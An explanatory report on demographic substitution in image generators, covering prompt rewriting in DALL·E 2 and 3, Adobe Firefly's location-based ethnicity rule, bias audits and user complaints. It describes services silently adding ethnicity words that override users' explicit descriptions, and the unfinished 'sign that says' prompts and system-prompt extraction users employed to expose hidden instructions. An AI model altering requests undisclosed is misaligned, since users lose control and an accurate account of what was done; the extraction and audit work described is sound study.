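# How image generators change the race and religious dress of the people they draw, and what happens when qualifiers are added to the prompt

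## How a short prompt becomes a picture of a particular person

Image generators turn a typed description, called the prompt, into a picture. In March 2025 a new user of Adobe's generator, Firefly, asked it for a fairy, a country singer, a rock star and other types of person, without naming an ethnicity. The user wrote in a complaint on Adobe's forum, *DEI and Woke crap* (2025), that every request returned two Black men, one white woman and one Asian person.

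A picture of a fairy has to show a skin colour, even though the word "fairy" doesn't specify one. Alvero, Varuvel Dennison and colleagues (2026) similarly note in *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* that a user who asks for a doctor, or just "a person", gets a face with an age, a skin tone, a hairstyle and an expression they never mentioned.

In this report, an *underspecified prompt* is a request for a picture of a person that doesn't state traits such as race or gender. The *default* is what a system draws when the prompt leaves a trait open. It is usually a mix of results, for example ninety white teachers and ten of other races in a hundred tries. A *qualifier* is a word or phrase that specifies a trait, such as "South Asian" or "elderly", and either the user or the service can add it. *Demographic substitution* is when a system depicts a race, ethnicity or religious dress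 that the prompt did not specify and its context does not suggest.

"A fisherman in medieval Norway" suggests an ethnicity without naming one, so a picture can plainly depart from the prompt. "A teacher in a classroom" suggests very little, so it makes more sense to examine whom the generator draws by default across many pictures than to ask whether any one picture is wrong. Fairies are harder to judge because there is no real population to compare the pictures with, only a tradition of illustration.

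### From typed words to finished picture

Given a short prompt such as "a teacher in a classroom", some services first use a language model to expand or alter the text before the image model sees it, a step called *prompt rewriting*. OpenAI's DALL·E 3 did this, and its programming interface returned the *revised prompt* along with the image. A developer gave an example in the OpenAI forum thread *Why is Dalle3 API prompt re-write is overly focused on ethnicity?* The original prompt described a child named Kate making pizza with her friends. The revised prompt described the child as Caucasian and her four friends as a Hispanic boy, a Black boy, a South Asian girl and a Middle Eastern girl. Someone who runs an open model on their own computer normally skips this step.

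Next, the *text encoder* cuts the prompt into words and fragments of words and turns each into a long list of numbers, adjusted for the words around it. These numbers guide the picture. Much of the research uses Stable Diffusion, a family of downloadable generators. Its first versions took their encoder from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with their captions, so the numbers for "teacher" already partly reflect the pictures whose captions included that word.

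The picture itself starts as random noise. During training, the developers add noise to captioned images and the model learns to undo the damage. To make a new picture, it runs that skill on pure noise: a network estimates which part of the current mess is noise, the program removes some of it, and the cycle repeats. At each step *cross-attention* lets each region of the picture draw on the words of the prompt, so that the patch turning into a face draws mostly on "teacher" and the patch behind it mostly on "classroom". (The separation is far from perfect.)

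Many of these models also exaggerate the effect of the prompt. The network makes one noise estimate with the prompt and one with a blank prompt, and the program extrapolates from the difference:

$$\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon_{\text{blank}} + w\,(\epsilon_{\text{prompt}} - \epsilon_{\text{blank}})$$

At $w = 1$ the prompt's effect is not amplified. Gupta and Brown (2026) compared four Stable Diffusion versions in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, using $w = 7.5$ and 30 rounds of noise removal, both common settings. A high $w$ makes pictures match the text more closely but differ less from one another. This is plausibly one reason a trait found in only a majority of the training pictures can appear in nearly all the generated ones, though Gupta and Brown did not vary $w$ to test this.

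After the last round of noise removal, a decoder turns the result into pixels, and a commercial service may run a safety filter on the image. Different starting noise produces a different teacher. Some newer systems build the image piece by piece instead of removing noise from the whole image, but they also have to fill in the teacher's face.

### Where an unrequested trait comes from

Suppose that the teacher comes back as a South Asian woman. At least three different things could have happened.

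A South Asian woman in a picture of a teacher may come from the training data. Some of the training pictures with captions about teachers and classrooms showed South Asian women, so over a hundred tries some of the results will too. If so, the image model received exactly the words the user typed. The people a model draws by default need not resemble the real profession. Gupta and Brown found that three of their four Stable Diffusion versions drew men in 76 to 83% of their pictures of teachers, although 74% of the American teachers in their comparison figures are women. The newest version, SD 3 Medium, drew 45% men. The pictures that developers remove before training also affect the results. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card*, filters against sexual imagery removed a disproportionate number of pictures of women, and loosening those filters reduced the model's bias against generating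 women.

The service may instead have added the words. If a rewriting step changes the prompt to "a South Asian woman teaching in a classroom", the image model draws that as it would any other prompt. Such an *injected qualifier* depends on the instruction the service wrote, so a hundred requests might produce equal numbers of teachers from half a dozen ethnicities, a mix that few real schools have on staff.

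The last possibility is a rule based on the user's location. The service works out roughly where the request comes from and favours ethnicities common there, as Adobe's Firefly does. The same prompt would then produce South Asian teachers most of the time for a user in Mumbai and hardly ever for a user in Warsaw. Such a rule may well work by adding a qualifier to the prompt, chosen according to the user's location.

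You can't tell from a single picture which of these is responsible, and they can act together. This makes systems hard to compare. *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (2025) found that with plain prompts for chief executives, software engineers and teachers, SDXL Turbo and Grok-2 Image drew mostly white people, while DALL·E 3 drew mostly Asian people. DALL·E 3 rewrites prompts, so its Asian teachers may owe more to added words than to what the image model learned from its training pictures.

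### Why companies stepped in, and whether the skew is still there

Without intervention, the image models of 2022 drew a narrow range of people. OpenAI began to intervene that July, aiming for pictures that "more accurately reflect the diversity of the world's population" (*Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*). Changing how a system handles prompts is much cheaper than collecting new pictures and retraining the model.

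*Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues, 2023) made the academic case for concern. It cited a long line of psychological research showing that repeated exposure to stereotypical images, real or fake, makes people's social categories more rigid, and that these stereotypes predict discrimination and hostility. A generator that makes millions of pictures a day could expose people to a great many such images.

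To measure the skew, researchers gave Stable Diffusion the prompt "A photo of the face of" followed by one of ten occupations, and made 100 images for each. They sorted the faces with CLIP, the model that also supplies Stable Diffusion's text encoder. They ran real portraits of people who identified as white, Black or Asian through CLIP, averaged its numerical output for each group, and gave each generated face the label of the nearest average. By this measure, 99% of the "software developer" faces were white, compared with 56% of software developers in the United States. All the faces generated for nurses, housekeepers and flight attendants counted as female.

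The model also reversed a real difference between two jobs. In American labour statistics, a greater share of cooks than of chefs are white, but the model drew mostly non-white cooks and mostly white chefs. This fits the prestige of the two jobs better than it fits the people who do them. Pictures without people were also skewed by region. When a prompt for a front door named no place, 99% of the doors that Stable Diffusion drew were closer to its "North America" doors than to its Asian or African ones.

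The method used only three racial categories, so a Latino or Middle Eastern face had to be put in one that didn't fit, and the tool that sorted the faces was part of the system being tested. These weaknesses probably can't explain a gap as wide as the one between 99% and 56%, but they make the 99% figure itself less reliable than the finding that there is a gap.

In *Stable Bias*, Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues (2023) grouped generated faces by visual likeness instead of labelling them by race. They made 2,040 pictures from 68 prompts that combined words for ethnicity and gender, with "unspecified" among the options, and used an algorithm to sort the pictures into 24 clusters. Then they generated portraits for 146 professions with Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 2 and DALL·E 2, and counted how many fell into each cluster. One cluster contained 40.1% of the portraits. The most common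 ethnicity words in the prompts for that cluster were "Caucasian" and "White", followed by no ethnicity, and the most common gender terms were an unspecified person and "man". When a prompt specified neither ethnicity nor gender, the pictures tended to resemble those of white men.

They also ranked the professions by the share of Black workers in US labour statistics, cut the ranking into fifths, and compared each fifth with the share of portraits in clusters where "Black" was a leading prompt word:

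| Professions by share of Black workers | Actual workforce | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 2 | DALL·E 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 4.7% | 6.6% | 4.8% | 3.9% |
| Second fifth | 7.1% | 8.2% | 4.9% | 4.3% |
| Middle fifth | 10.5% | 7.3% | 8.1% | 3.4% |
| Fourth fifth | 14.4% | 11.2% | 11.4% | 5.3% |
| Highest fifth | 22.1% | 16.8% | 16.1% | 4.5% |

The two Stable Diffusion models loosely track the racial makeup of the workforce but underrepresent Black workers in the professions where they are most common. This bias is much milder than in Bianchi and colleagues' pictures of software developers, who were nearly all white, partly because each figure here averages over about thirty professions. DALL·E 2's results barely change with the profession. This is odd because DALL·E 2 was the system with an intervention in place, and Bianchi and colleagues had seen a range of skin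 tones in its pictures of occupations. Luccioni and colleagues could use DALL·E 2 only through OpenAI's interface, so they couldn't check whether the company was adding words to the prompts. The DALL·E 2 column therefore can't count as evidence about an unmodified model, and the reason for its pattern is unclear.

The most useful audit of more recent models is *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (Wei, Gulati and colleagues, 2026). It covers eight openly available models released between 2023 and 2025, four Western and four Chinese. The researchers prompted each model for a photorealistic, front-facing portrait of a person and collected 1,000 faces per model. They then used FairFace, an automatic classifier, to estimate race, gender and age.

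Three of the eight models (Proteus, SANA and Kolors) gave more than 80% white faces, although Wei and colleagues estimate that white people make up around 11% of the world's population. Hunyuan, from China, gave about 90% Asian faces. Black people make up about 17% of the world's population by the same estimate, but their share of the output ranged from zero in SANA to 20% in Qwen-Image and Wan2.1, and four models produced no young Black women. The skew persists, but it is no longer safe to say that every open model draws white people by default.

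A model's country of origin explains little about the race of the people it draws. Kolors, a Chinese model, draws mostly white people. Switching to prompts in Chinese raised the share of white faces in three of the four Chinese models.

FairFace had trouble with Indian and Latino faces, and human raters also confused Indian, Latino and Middle Eastern faces with one another, so Wei and colleagues merged them all into "Others". That category hardly appeared except in Qwen-Image's pictures, and the audit doesn't show how many of the people in it were South Asian or Middle Eastern.

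How skewed the images seem also depends on which population they are compared with. Across twenty occupations, Gupta and Brown found that the white share rose from 56.7% in Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 62.0% in SD 3 Medium. Those figures are well above the white share of the world's population but close to that of the United States, where about 58% of residents were white and not Hispanic at the 2020 census. In *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026) used American census figures for all their comparisons, with prompts that named an occupation, a place or a surname. By that standard, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo drew too few white people, while Flux Schnell and Google's Imagen 4 Fast drew too many. All three drew too few Black people.

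## What users reported, and the signs that showed hidden words

Users of commercial image services sometimes post a picture on a forum when it shows someone they didn't expect. These posts usually describe single pictures rather than large samples, so they are poor evidence of how often this happens. But in 2022, a few of them exposed a change to users' prompts that OpenAI had announced without explaining.

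### Elves, fairies and dwarves

The "South Asian Dark Elf" comes from *Why is Dalle3 API prompt re-write is overly focused on ethnicity?*, the OpenAI forum thread about the children making pizza, which was last active in January 2024. A user defending DALL·E 3's rewriting of prompts mentioned the elf as a funny side effect, "a small and hilarious price to pay" for less biased pictures. The user posted neither the prompt nor the picture, so the elf is only an anecdote, although the revised prompt in the same thread makes it plausible.

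In the Firefly complaint about fairies and country singers, *DEI and Woke crap*, the user added that "a terrible person" had returned four white men. Another forum member entered the same words and got three zombies and a Black man in an army outfit. The next day the user tried again with "champion", "genius", "business owner" and similar prompts. This time nearly all the people were women, about three-quarters of them non-white, while "liar" produced four white men. The exact pattern in the complaint had disappeared within a day, but the proportion of non-white people was about the same.

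Firefly users have complained of the reverse too. Cameron25458936y6fp (2024), in *Lack of Race Inclusive AI Renderings*, uploaded a photo of Black people, asked for a change of clothes, and got people of European or Hispanic descent. Volunteers replied that Firefly takes only composition and style from a reference photo, so the ethnicity has to go in the prompt. In March 2025, three days after the fairy complaint, another user reported in the same thread that naming the ethnicity in the prompt didn't work either. "Nordic girl on the beach" gave women who looked Asian, "African woman on the beach" gave someone resembling Paris Hilton, and an Irish farmer came out looking Filipino or perhaps Mexican. These results would fit a service that adds an ethnicity without checking whether the prompt already has one. A model that gives little weight to words like "Nordic" could also produce them, but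 a simple bias for or against one group would not.

Later complaints still point in every direction:

- abpositive (2025), in *STOP FORCING DIVERSITY INTO RESULTS*, was making historical illustrations and reported that requests for white people gave three people of colour out of four.
- In January 2026 angelac71422527 (2026), in *I asked for an african american woman and get a chinese woman*, asked Firefly to make a woman African American, and she came back Chinese.
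- In April a user in Canada, defaultgkxdz8mmrrmz (2026), in *Your Firefly AI image generator is only generating images of Asian people*, got nine Asian people out of ten, and nobody but Asian people after asking for none. (A volunteer explained that naming something in order to exclude it tends to put it in the picture.)
- In June LISA200072 (2026), in *Used credits to generate a character of color which went fine*, had a character of colour suddenly turn into a white man.

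These changes are a practical problem for fantasy writers and role-players, who need pictures to match characters they have already described. Cowan (2024) admitted in *Are AI Image Generators Improving Skin Color and Racial or Ethnicity Bias?* that the OpenArt-generated cover of her mermaid novel shows the heroine with a different skin colour from the one she has in the book.

In April 2025 a player in the forum thread *D&D General AI Art for D&D* asked HiDream, an open image model, for a "freckled dark brown-skinned African dwarf woman" and got one who didn't look dark-skinned. To get closer, the player had to use several add-on files that adjust the model and keep repeating her ethnicity and skin colour in the prompt. The player was running HiDream on a home computer, with no company's software adding words to the prompt, so the problem was in the model. Another player suspected that the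 captions in its training data hardly ever call anyone "brown-skinned".

### The sign with nothing on it

When OpenAI announced on July 18, 2022 that DALL·E 2 would draw a wider range of people, it mentioned a "new technique" without describing it. In a forum thread from the same day, *DALLE - OpenAI is changing users prompts to be more diverse*, a user repeated a claim from Reddit that OpenAI was altering users' prompts. A storyboard artist in the thread had noticed that the ethnicity of some characters seemed to vary at random, but had doubts about "forced diversity", since DALL·E had no trouble drawing Black people on request.

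Pictures of people couldn't prove that hidden words were being added to prompts, because retraining the model could also have produced more varied faces. To prove it, users had to get the hidden words themselves to appear.

Richard Zhang of Adobe Research gave DALL·E 2 the unfinished prompt "a person holding a sign that says" and got a Black woman holding a sign that read "BLACK", according to New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female' to some image prompts* (2022). He tried two more unfinished prompts, both for pixel art. The one for a person with a text sign produced a woman whose sign read "FEMALE", and the one for a stick figure in front of a sign produced a man with the caption "BLACK MALE".

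Andy Baio ran a parallel test on the day of the announcement, using only the prompt "a sign that spells", as Offert and Phan (2022) recount in *A Sign That Spells*. DALL·E 2 returned people holding signs with words such as "woman", "Africa", "black", "Asian" and "female". Baio hadn't asked for any people, which suggests that the software wasn't very selective about which prompts it added words to.

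The inference depends on where the extra word lands. In captions, the words after "a sign that says" are normally the words on the sign, so a model trained on captions learns to paint them there. Now suppose that OpenAI's software adds "black" to the end of Zhang's prompt:

| | Text |
|---|---|
| What Zhang typed | a person holding a sign that says |
| What the image model received | a person holding a sign that says black |

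OpenAI would have meant the word to describe the person, but grammatically it reads as the text of the sign, so the model paints it there. The word probably also affects the person through cross-attention, which would explain why the woman was Black. With an ordinary prompt, the user can't tell from the image that a word was added. If the software turns "a firefighter" into "a firefighter black", the user just sees a Black firefighter.

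DALL·E 2 probably didn't come up with the words by itself, because it could barely write. Jamie Simon, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told New Scientist that coherent text rarely appeared in generated images unless it was in the prompt. In *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2*, Daras and Dimakis (2022) asked for two farmers talking about vegetables, with subtitles, but didn't supply the wording, and the subtitles were gibberish. Even with the wording supplied, the model often failed. The Decoder's *OpenAI's DALL-E 2 develops a hidden vocabulary* gives an example from OpenAI's own research, in which a sign meant to read "Deep Learning" came out as "Deinp Lerpt".

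The one exception was "STOP", which an early user found DALL·E 2 could spell reliably as long as it was on a stop sign (*What DALL-E 2 can and cannot do*). So the model could reproduce a word that appears on many real signs. "BLACK" might be another such word, since many photographs of protests include "Black Lives Matter" placards. This would be a serious objection if Zhang's first picture were the only one, but this explanation is much weaker for "FEMALE", and weaker still for "BLACK MALE" next to a stick figure, which has no skin colour to label.

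None of these accounts includes the number of blank signs that were filled with ordinary nonsense, which people had little reason to post. That hardly matters here, because the claim is only that OpenAI sometimes added words, and a few clear examples are enough when each would be so unlikely if it had added none. OpenAI refused New Scientist the access it wanted for its own tests, but a spokesperson confirmed that the company was modifying some prompts.

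### "Ethnically ambiguous"

The next stray words came from Bing Image Creator, Microsoft's free service built on DALL·E 3. Know Your Meme's *Ethnically Ambiguous AI Prompt Injection* dates the earliest examples to October 2, 2023, when one X user posted a picture with the words "ethnically ambiguous" added to it. Another posted fake security-camera footage of the rapper Drake running from a bear, with the same phrase in the image. Two days later the phrase appeared in the fourth panel of a comic about Drake. On November 26, a user who had asked for a meme of swords pointing at Homer Simpson got a picture with the label "Ethinically Ambigaus". The Homer in that picture was Black, according to Know Your Meme's *Why Is AI Inserting The Phrase 'Ethnically Ambiguous' Into AI-Generated Images?* (2023).

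Users also rediscovered that asking for an image with text, without specifying the text, could reveal words hidden in the prompt. One user wrote on X that if you asked Bing for a cartoon with a caption and didn't supply the caption, the caption usually contained the name of a race.

The wording is the best clue. Hardly anyone captions a cartoon "ethnically ambiguous", so a model is unlikely to have picked up the habit from its training pictures. The phrase sounds much more like part of an instruction about whom to draw, and comics and memes have plenty of places where a model might put stray text. However, the prompts named Drake and Homer Simpson, and a step meant for unspecified people should have left such specific characters alone. OpenAI's system card for DALL·E 3 describes a rewriting step that gives people specific attributes, but "ethnically ambiguous" is very vague, and the service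 belonged to Microsoft. The pictures are good evidence that something was adding words, but they don't show whose software it was.

### A hand-washing notice in 2025

Some Firefly users had suspected since at least March 2023 that hidden words were being added to their prompts. That month, one user blamed "racial modifiers" for the look of a dwarf and a cosmonaut (*The injection of racial modifiers ruins some prompts*, 2023). The clearest evidence came by accident two and a half years later, when dennis_2510 wanted a sign telling employees to wash their hands before returning to work, and Firefly produced signs with the words "Asian", "latinx" and "Light skinned" on them (*Why would it add things about race?*, 2025).

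A volunteer on Adobe's forum tried it with Firefly's Image 4 model and got signs that mentioned light and dark skin tones. The volunteer guessed that Firefly was adding some diversity to the prompt and then confusing the description of the picture with the text for the sign, the same mechanism as in 2022. This is only a guess, but a one-off glitch is unlikely because a second person got the same kind of result.

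In one way this is better evidence than Zhang's, since the user wasn't looking for hidden words and hadn't left a blank for the generator to fill. The user asked for a notice, not a picture of a person, although the word "employees" may have been enough to trigger an addition. Hand-washing notices headed "latinx" can't be common, which weakens another volunteer's explanation that Firefly must have been trained on such imagery.

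A readable word on a sign is weaker evidence of hidden prompt words than it used to be. By December 2025 OpenAI was advertising a model that could handle dense, small text, and a language model that rewrites the prompt might also specify a plausible slogan for a blank sign. Anyone repeating Zhang's test now would have to look for words that are hard to explain otherwise, such as "Light skinned" rather than "Welcome".

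### Rolling the die again

An MIT student asked Playground AI for a professional profile photo and got back a white woman with blue eyes. The company's chief executive responded by asking the *Boston Globe* whether rolling a die once and getting a 1 proves that the die is biased. That's a fair objection to a single picture, but the test can be repeated. Luu did this in *A discussion of discussions on AI bias*, using Luu's own profile photo, which shows a Vietnamese face. None of the eight results shown looked clearly East or Southeast Asian. A tool that kept the face Asian half the time would fail to do so eight times in a row only once in 256 sets of eight. Luu chose which results to publish, so the true odds are less extreme, but the tool still looks biased. With a photo taken in summer, when Luu was tanned, most of the results looked South Asian or African, so the tool wasn't just making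 everyone white.

The news outlet Milwaukee Independent made 48 images trying to show a figure called Gillespie as a Black man. It corrected the prompt as it went, but kept getting a white man or someone whose race was unclear.

Even a long series of pictures from one person doesn't show how often a service makes mistakes, because people post the results that surprise them. If a service makes a million pictures of people a day and gets one in ten thousand badly wrong, that is a hundred strange pictures a day, enough to fill a forum. A service that got a third of its pictures wrong might not lead to more posts, because its users would stop finding the mistakes worth posting.

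Users also made opposite complaints about the same products. KylaPearce-97eb, in *Correcting Bias in AI Image Generation*, found that the image tool from Articulate, which makes software for online courses, drew only white people unless the prompt gave a race. Within about a year, another customer reported that it drew almost only Black and brown people, though the product may have changed in between. While some DALL·E 3 users were objecting to added ethnicities, jolewilliampeterson wrote in *Diversity in random images* in October 2024 that 95% of the people it drew were white, and that someone eating a pizza would always be a white man.

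Two users in different jobs could make opposite complaints about ChatGPT in the same week and both be right. Snyder, in *ChatGPT made pictures of 1,125 people at work*, found that the people were white and male by default, but that for some jobs, such as human resources, ChatGPT had a strange tendency to draw a happy Black woman with a laptop.

Working out what caused a picture is harder still. In the OpenAI forum thread *What's with the strong racial bias programmed into AI?*, one commenter attributed an unexpected result to the film *Black Panther*, since a user who types "black panther" and means the animal may get something closer to the superhero. This can happen without hidden words. Asking the chatbot for an explanation doesn't help much, either. *ChatGPT image bias* (Popular AI, 2026), a November newsletter article about ChatGPT still changing the people in users' pictures, warns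 against relying on a bad image or on a chatbot's explanation of one.

A revised prompt is much better evidence, because it records what was added. One developer had ChatGPT turn a childhood memory of a farm in the early 1990s into a prompt for DALL·E 3, and posted the result in *WOW, massive unwanted diversity injected into Dall-E API prompt*. The original prompt gave no ethnicities. In the revised prompt, the boy was Hispanic, his mother South Asian, his father Black and his younger brother white, and a neighbour named Leroy Cook became an unnamed Middle Eastern man in a pickup truck. The image may not match the revised prompt, though, and the developer thought DALL·E 3 had shown the added diversity poorly.

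## What the companies say they do to prompts

A revised prompt shows what a service added to one request, but not when the service adds words or how it chooses them. Outsiders can learn that only from the company. OpenAI, Adobe and Google have all explained part of what they do, in blog posts, technical documents, a conference talk and replies to annoyed customers, though the newest documents are the least informative.

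### The firefighter rule

In July 2022, OpenAI announced that it was applying a new technique to DALL·E 2 "at the system level" when a prompt described a person without specifying race or gender, and gave "firefighter" as an example. This means the change was in the software around the image model, and the model itself could stay as it was. A spokesperson told New Scientist that if a prompt described a generic person, the software instructed DALL·E 2 to add a certain race and gender, "with weights based on the world's population".

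By Wei and colleagues' estimates of the world's population, a hundred firefighters drawn this way would include about 11 white people and 17 Black people, whether the prompt came from Lagos or Oslo. The rule also depends on the prompt's wording, even when the subject implies details that the wording leaves out. "A Viking" specifies neither race nor gender, so the rule, taken literally, applies to the Viking as much as to the firefighter.

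OpenAI gave one figure for how well this worked, from an internal evaluation in which users were 12 times more likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds. It didn't give the starting rate. If the figure compares two percentages, the starting rate can't have been above about 8%, because twelve times anything higher would exceed 100%. The rise could have been from 1% to 12% or from 8% to 96%. The figure also measures only variety, so a user who asked for a Viking and got a Korean woman could have truthfully reported a diverse picture.

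The stated weights are hard to reconcile with Luccioni and colleagues' results for DALL·E 2. Weighting by world population should have put something like 17% of portraits in the "Black" clusters, but the share stayed at about 3 to 5% whatever the profession. Perhaps the software missed many prompts, or the added word often changed the face too little to move it to another cluster. Signs reading "BLACK" and "FEMALE" had shown that OpenAI was adding words, but nobody outside the company could check how often, or with what weights. Mhairi Aitken of the Alan Turing Institute complained to New Scientist that without such transparency, people can only speculate about what a company has done.

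### A language model takes over the job

When a small group of early users tried DALL·E 3, the people in their pictures were mostly white, young and female, according to OpenAI's system card of October 2023 (a company's account of a system's risks and what it did about them). ChatGPT was already writing the prompts that DALL·E 3 received, so OpenAI changed ChatGPT's instructions to make it describe a wider range of people and let it choose the words.

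OpenAI uses the term *grounding* for adding specific traits to a prompt that leaves them open. In its example, a cat dancing to music becomes an orange cat dancing to calypso. DALL·E 3 follows detailed descriptions well, so a more specific prompt leaves less of the image to the model's defaults. The software was supposed to add traits only when a prompt needed them.

OpenAI also used the same rewriting step to remove the names of public figures, which could leave a prompt without the ethnicity that grounding is meant to supply. A prompt for Kim Jong-un playing the ukulele in Hawaii became one for "a political leader", and LeBron James as a jockey became "a professional basketball player". Both rewrites removed the person's ethnicity along with the name. The rewrite of a prompt for Nelson Mandela in a Black Panther suit kept his ethnicity by asking for an elderly Black politician. OpenAI doesn't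 explain why the results differ, or whether the unnamed political leader would then count as a person whose ethnicity needs to be specified.

To see how well the rewriting worked, OpenAI scored several versions of it. Some used the original instructions to ChatGPT and some the revised ones, and some had a second language model go over the prompt again:

| Instructions to ChatGPT | Second rewriting step | Score |
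|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 60.8 |
| Original | Fine-tuned GPT-3.5 | 71.1 |
| Original | GPT-4 | 71.6 |
| Revised (the version OpenAI launched) | None | 64.0 |
| Revised | GPT-4 | 75.3 |
| Revised | Fine-tuned GPT-3.5 | 77.1 |

The scores combine accuracy on several sub-tasks, and OpenAI warns that they are meaningful only relative to each other, so 64.0 doesn't mean that ChatGPT handled 64% of prompts correctly. The best version gained 16.3 points over the starting point, and the version OpenAI launched gained 3.2, about a fifth as much. Even with the original instructions, adding a second rewriting step helped more than revising the instructions did. OpenAI left the second step out because of a trade-off between speed, performance and the user's experience.

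These tests also evaluated the text of prompts. According to OpenAI, they measured whether ChatGPT had added race and gender to the prompts that needed them, and what mix of races and genders it had added. A prompt could pass even if the resulting picture didn't match the added words.

OpenAI admits that the rewriting sometimes went too far, especially in early versions. One original prompt asked for tiny potato kings on thrones, overlooking a kingdom of potato farms. The rewritten one has a palace of golden potatoes, and among the potato citizens stand "a middle-aged Filipino man with tan skin and curly dark hair" and a young white woman with freckles. Nobody in the original had a race to leave out, since they were all potatoes. OpenAI's name for this is over-grounding, and it can add people to a scene or give human traits to things that aren't human. (An added word can also change the background,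 which is a separate problem.)

A prompt could also get past the diversity instructions altogether, as in another of OpenAI's examples, which asks for two employees of "The Bank of the People" with signs reading "we the people". OpenAI also concedes that the resulting mix of people may not match the population of any culture or region.

### Six descents and a family of four

The card doesn't include the instructions themselves. Users have posted text they say they got out of the system, and two people quoted differing versions in *Why is Dalle3 API prompt re-write is overly focused on ethnicity?* Both versions tell ChatGPT to give each person's descent and gender and to make choices "grounded in reality". For example, people in one occupation shouldn't all share a race or gender. The first version allows the words "various" and "diverse" for groups of more than three, but the second bans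 them. Only the second, which a user attributed to ChatGPT, tells the model not to alter memes or the origins of fictional characters. It also tells the model to use all possible descents with equal probability, for instance "Caucasian, Hispanic, Black, Middle-Eastern, South Asian, White".

In its system card, OpenAI doesn't confirm that either text is genuine, and a chatbot may paraphrase its instructions when asked for them. The mismatch between the texts doesn't by itself prove that one is fake, because OpenAI says that ChatGPT and the programming interface sometimes had different safeguards.

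If ChatGPT followed the second version literally and picked one of the six descents at random for each person, a third of the people would be white, because "Caucasian" and "White" normally mean the same thing. Each of the other four groups would make up a sixth. East Asians aren't on the list, though the list is only supposed to give examples.

For a single firefighter this is a defensible mix. It works badly for a family, because the draw for the father takes no account of the draw for the mother. The chance that four relatives all belong to the same group is

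$$\left(\frac{2}{6}\right)^4 + 4\left(\frac{1}{6}\right)^4 = \frac{16 + 4}{1296} = \frac{20}{1296} \approx 1.5\%$$

Someone who asked for a family of four, without saying more, would get an all-white family 16 times in 1,296 tries, on average. They would get a family entirely from one of the other four groups 4 times, including one all-South-Asian family. The four relatives would come from four different groups one time in six.

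The farm family in *WOW, massive unwanted diversity injected into Dall-E API prompt* is of that last kind. As the developer who posted it conceded, the original prompt didn't say that the family was white or which country the farm was in, so no single person in the revised prompt is clearly wrong. But the original did say they were a family, and although adoption or remarriage could explain these four people, few readers would picture them from "the boy's family, including his parents and a younger brother".

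The revised prompt doesn't look like the result of independent draws, either. Counting the Middle Eastern man in the pickup truck, it has five people, one from each of the five groups. Random draws would do that only about 3% of the time. The revised prompt about children making pizza also has five people, one from each group. People post striking examples, so two of them can't establish a pattern, but the likely explanation is that a language model told to use several descents with equal probability can't draw at random, so it writes down one of each. For a family, this is worse than random draws because it almost rules out relatives of the same descent.

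The two revised prompts are also modest evidence that the quoted list is genuine, since they use its five groups and no others. However, the prompts came through the programming interface, while the user who quoted the list said it came from ChatGPT. The list doesn't include Filipinos, so when ChatGPT produced the Filipino man among the potatoes, either it went beyond the examples or OpenAI was using different wording at the time.

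### Adobe goes by location

Adobe chose a different rule for Firefly and explained it mainly on its user forum. In *generating incorrect nationalities* (2024), a long thread of complaints, an Adobe employee wrote in October 2023 that Adobe uses the location in a user's profile to show people with ethnicities similar to those in the user's region, unless the prompt names an ethnicity.

One of the forum's volunteer experts gave the reasoning in a reply further down. According to the expert, Adobe could make everyone look the same, but that would leave out a large share of its users. It could also put people from many places in every image, or draw people who look as if they come from the user's region. The expert said Adobe chose the last option, and thought it would be nice if users could switch the rule off or choose another region.

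Nearly two years later the rule was apparently still in place, though the explanation had changed slightly. In *Alle Fotos mit Personen enthalten zumeist farbige Menschen*, itsf999 (2025) wrote from Europe that every picture with several people showed mostly people of colour, and that 99% of the customers for these graphics were white. Adobe's support team replied that Firefly uses the person's "geolocation". If someone connects through a VPN, which routes their internet traffic through another place, Firefly uses the VPN's location. Geolocation can differ from the location in a profile. A Norwegian designer on a work trip to Singapore would get Norwegians if Firefly used the profile location, but Singaporeans if it used geolocation.

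Some users saw the results the rule predicts. One in India got Indians whenever the prompt contained "man" or "woman", while a volunteer who replied got mostly Europeans. In *Bias in human images prompt* (2024), an Adobe employee logged in from Singapore complained that Firefly defaulted to the local ethnicity and offered no way to choose a multi-ethnic group.

Other reports don't fit a location rule. A user in eastern Kentucky couldn't get a white football player. itsf999 wasn't using a VPN, or at most used one with a server at home, so such a rule should have produced mostly white people.

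*Harm and Bias Evaluation and Solution for Adobe Firefly* (Li, 2024), a talk by an Adobe engineering manager, suggests why. Its slide on reducing bias once Firefly is in use lists two measures: "Increasing variety during prompt inference" and customized strategies for different regions. "Prompt inference" presumably refers to when Firefly processes a prompt. If Adobe used both measures, the regional strategies would pull results towards the local population and added variety away from it, so what a user saw would depend on which was stronger. Added variety would also explain the word "latinx" on a hand-washing notice much better than location would. The slide has only a line on each measure, and Li doesn't say how either works.

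Despite the promise, naming an ethnicity did not always override the default. The thread opens with a complaint that only one of four Vikings looked northern European, and that adding "northern European" to the prompt made practically no difference. Another user tried "African", "African American", "melanated" and "black", and none of the results matched. When itsf999 took Adobe's advice and mentioned white skin, Firefly rejected one of the prompts without giving a reason. An Adobe community manager asked to see the rejected prompt.

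Adobe's more polished accounts cover other topics. *Building with everyone is just building better*, an essay by its product equity team, says that early Firefly models reinforced stereotypes by showing a narrow set of people for prompts such as "CEO" or "doctor". Adobe analysed more than 200,000 images and prompts, then improved its training sets and image labels. The essay doesn't mention location or changes to prompts, so someone who read only that would think Adobe had solved the problem in the training data. Adobe's *Reducing biased and harmful outcomes in generative AI* lists the exaggeration of stereotypes among four problems that its evaluation of prompts focused on.

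### Gemini's soldiers

In February 2024 Google added a feature to its Gemini app that generated pictures of people, and about three weeks later it switched the feature off. Users had posted Gemini's pictures of Black and Asian people in German uniforms from 1943, and of American founding fathers who weren't white, and a political row had followed. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024), Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, explained what had happened.

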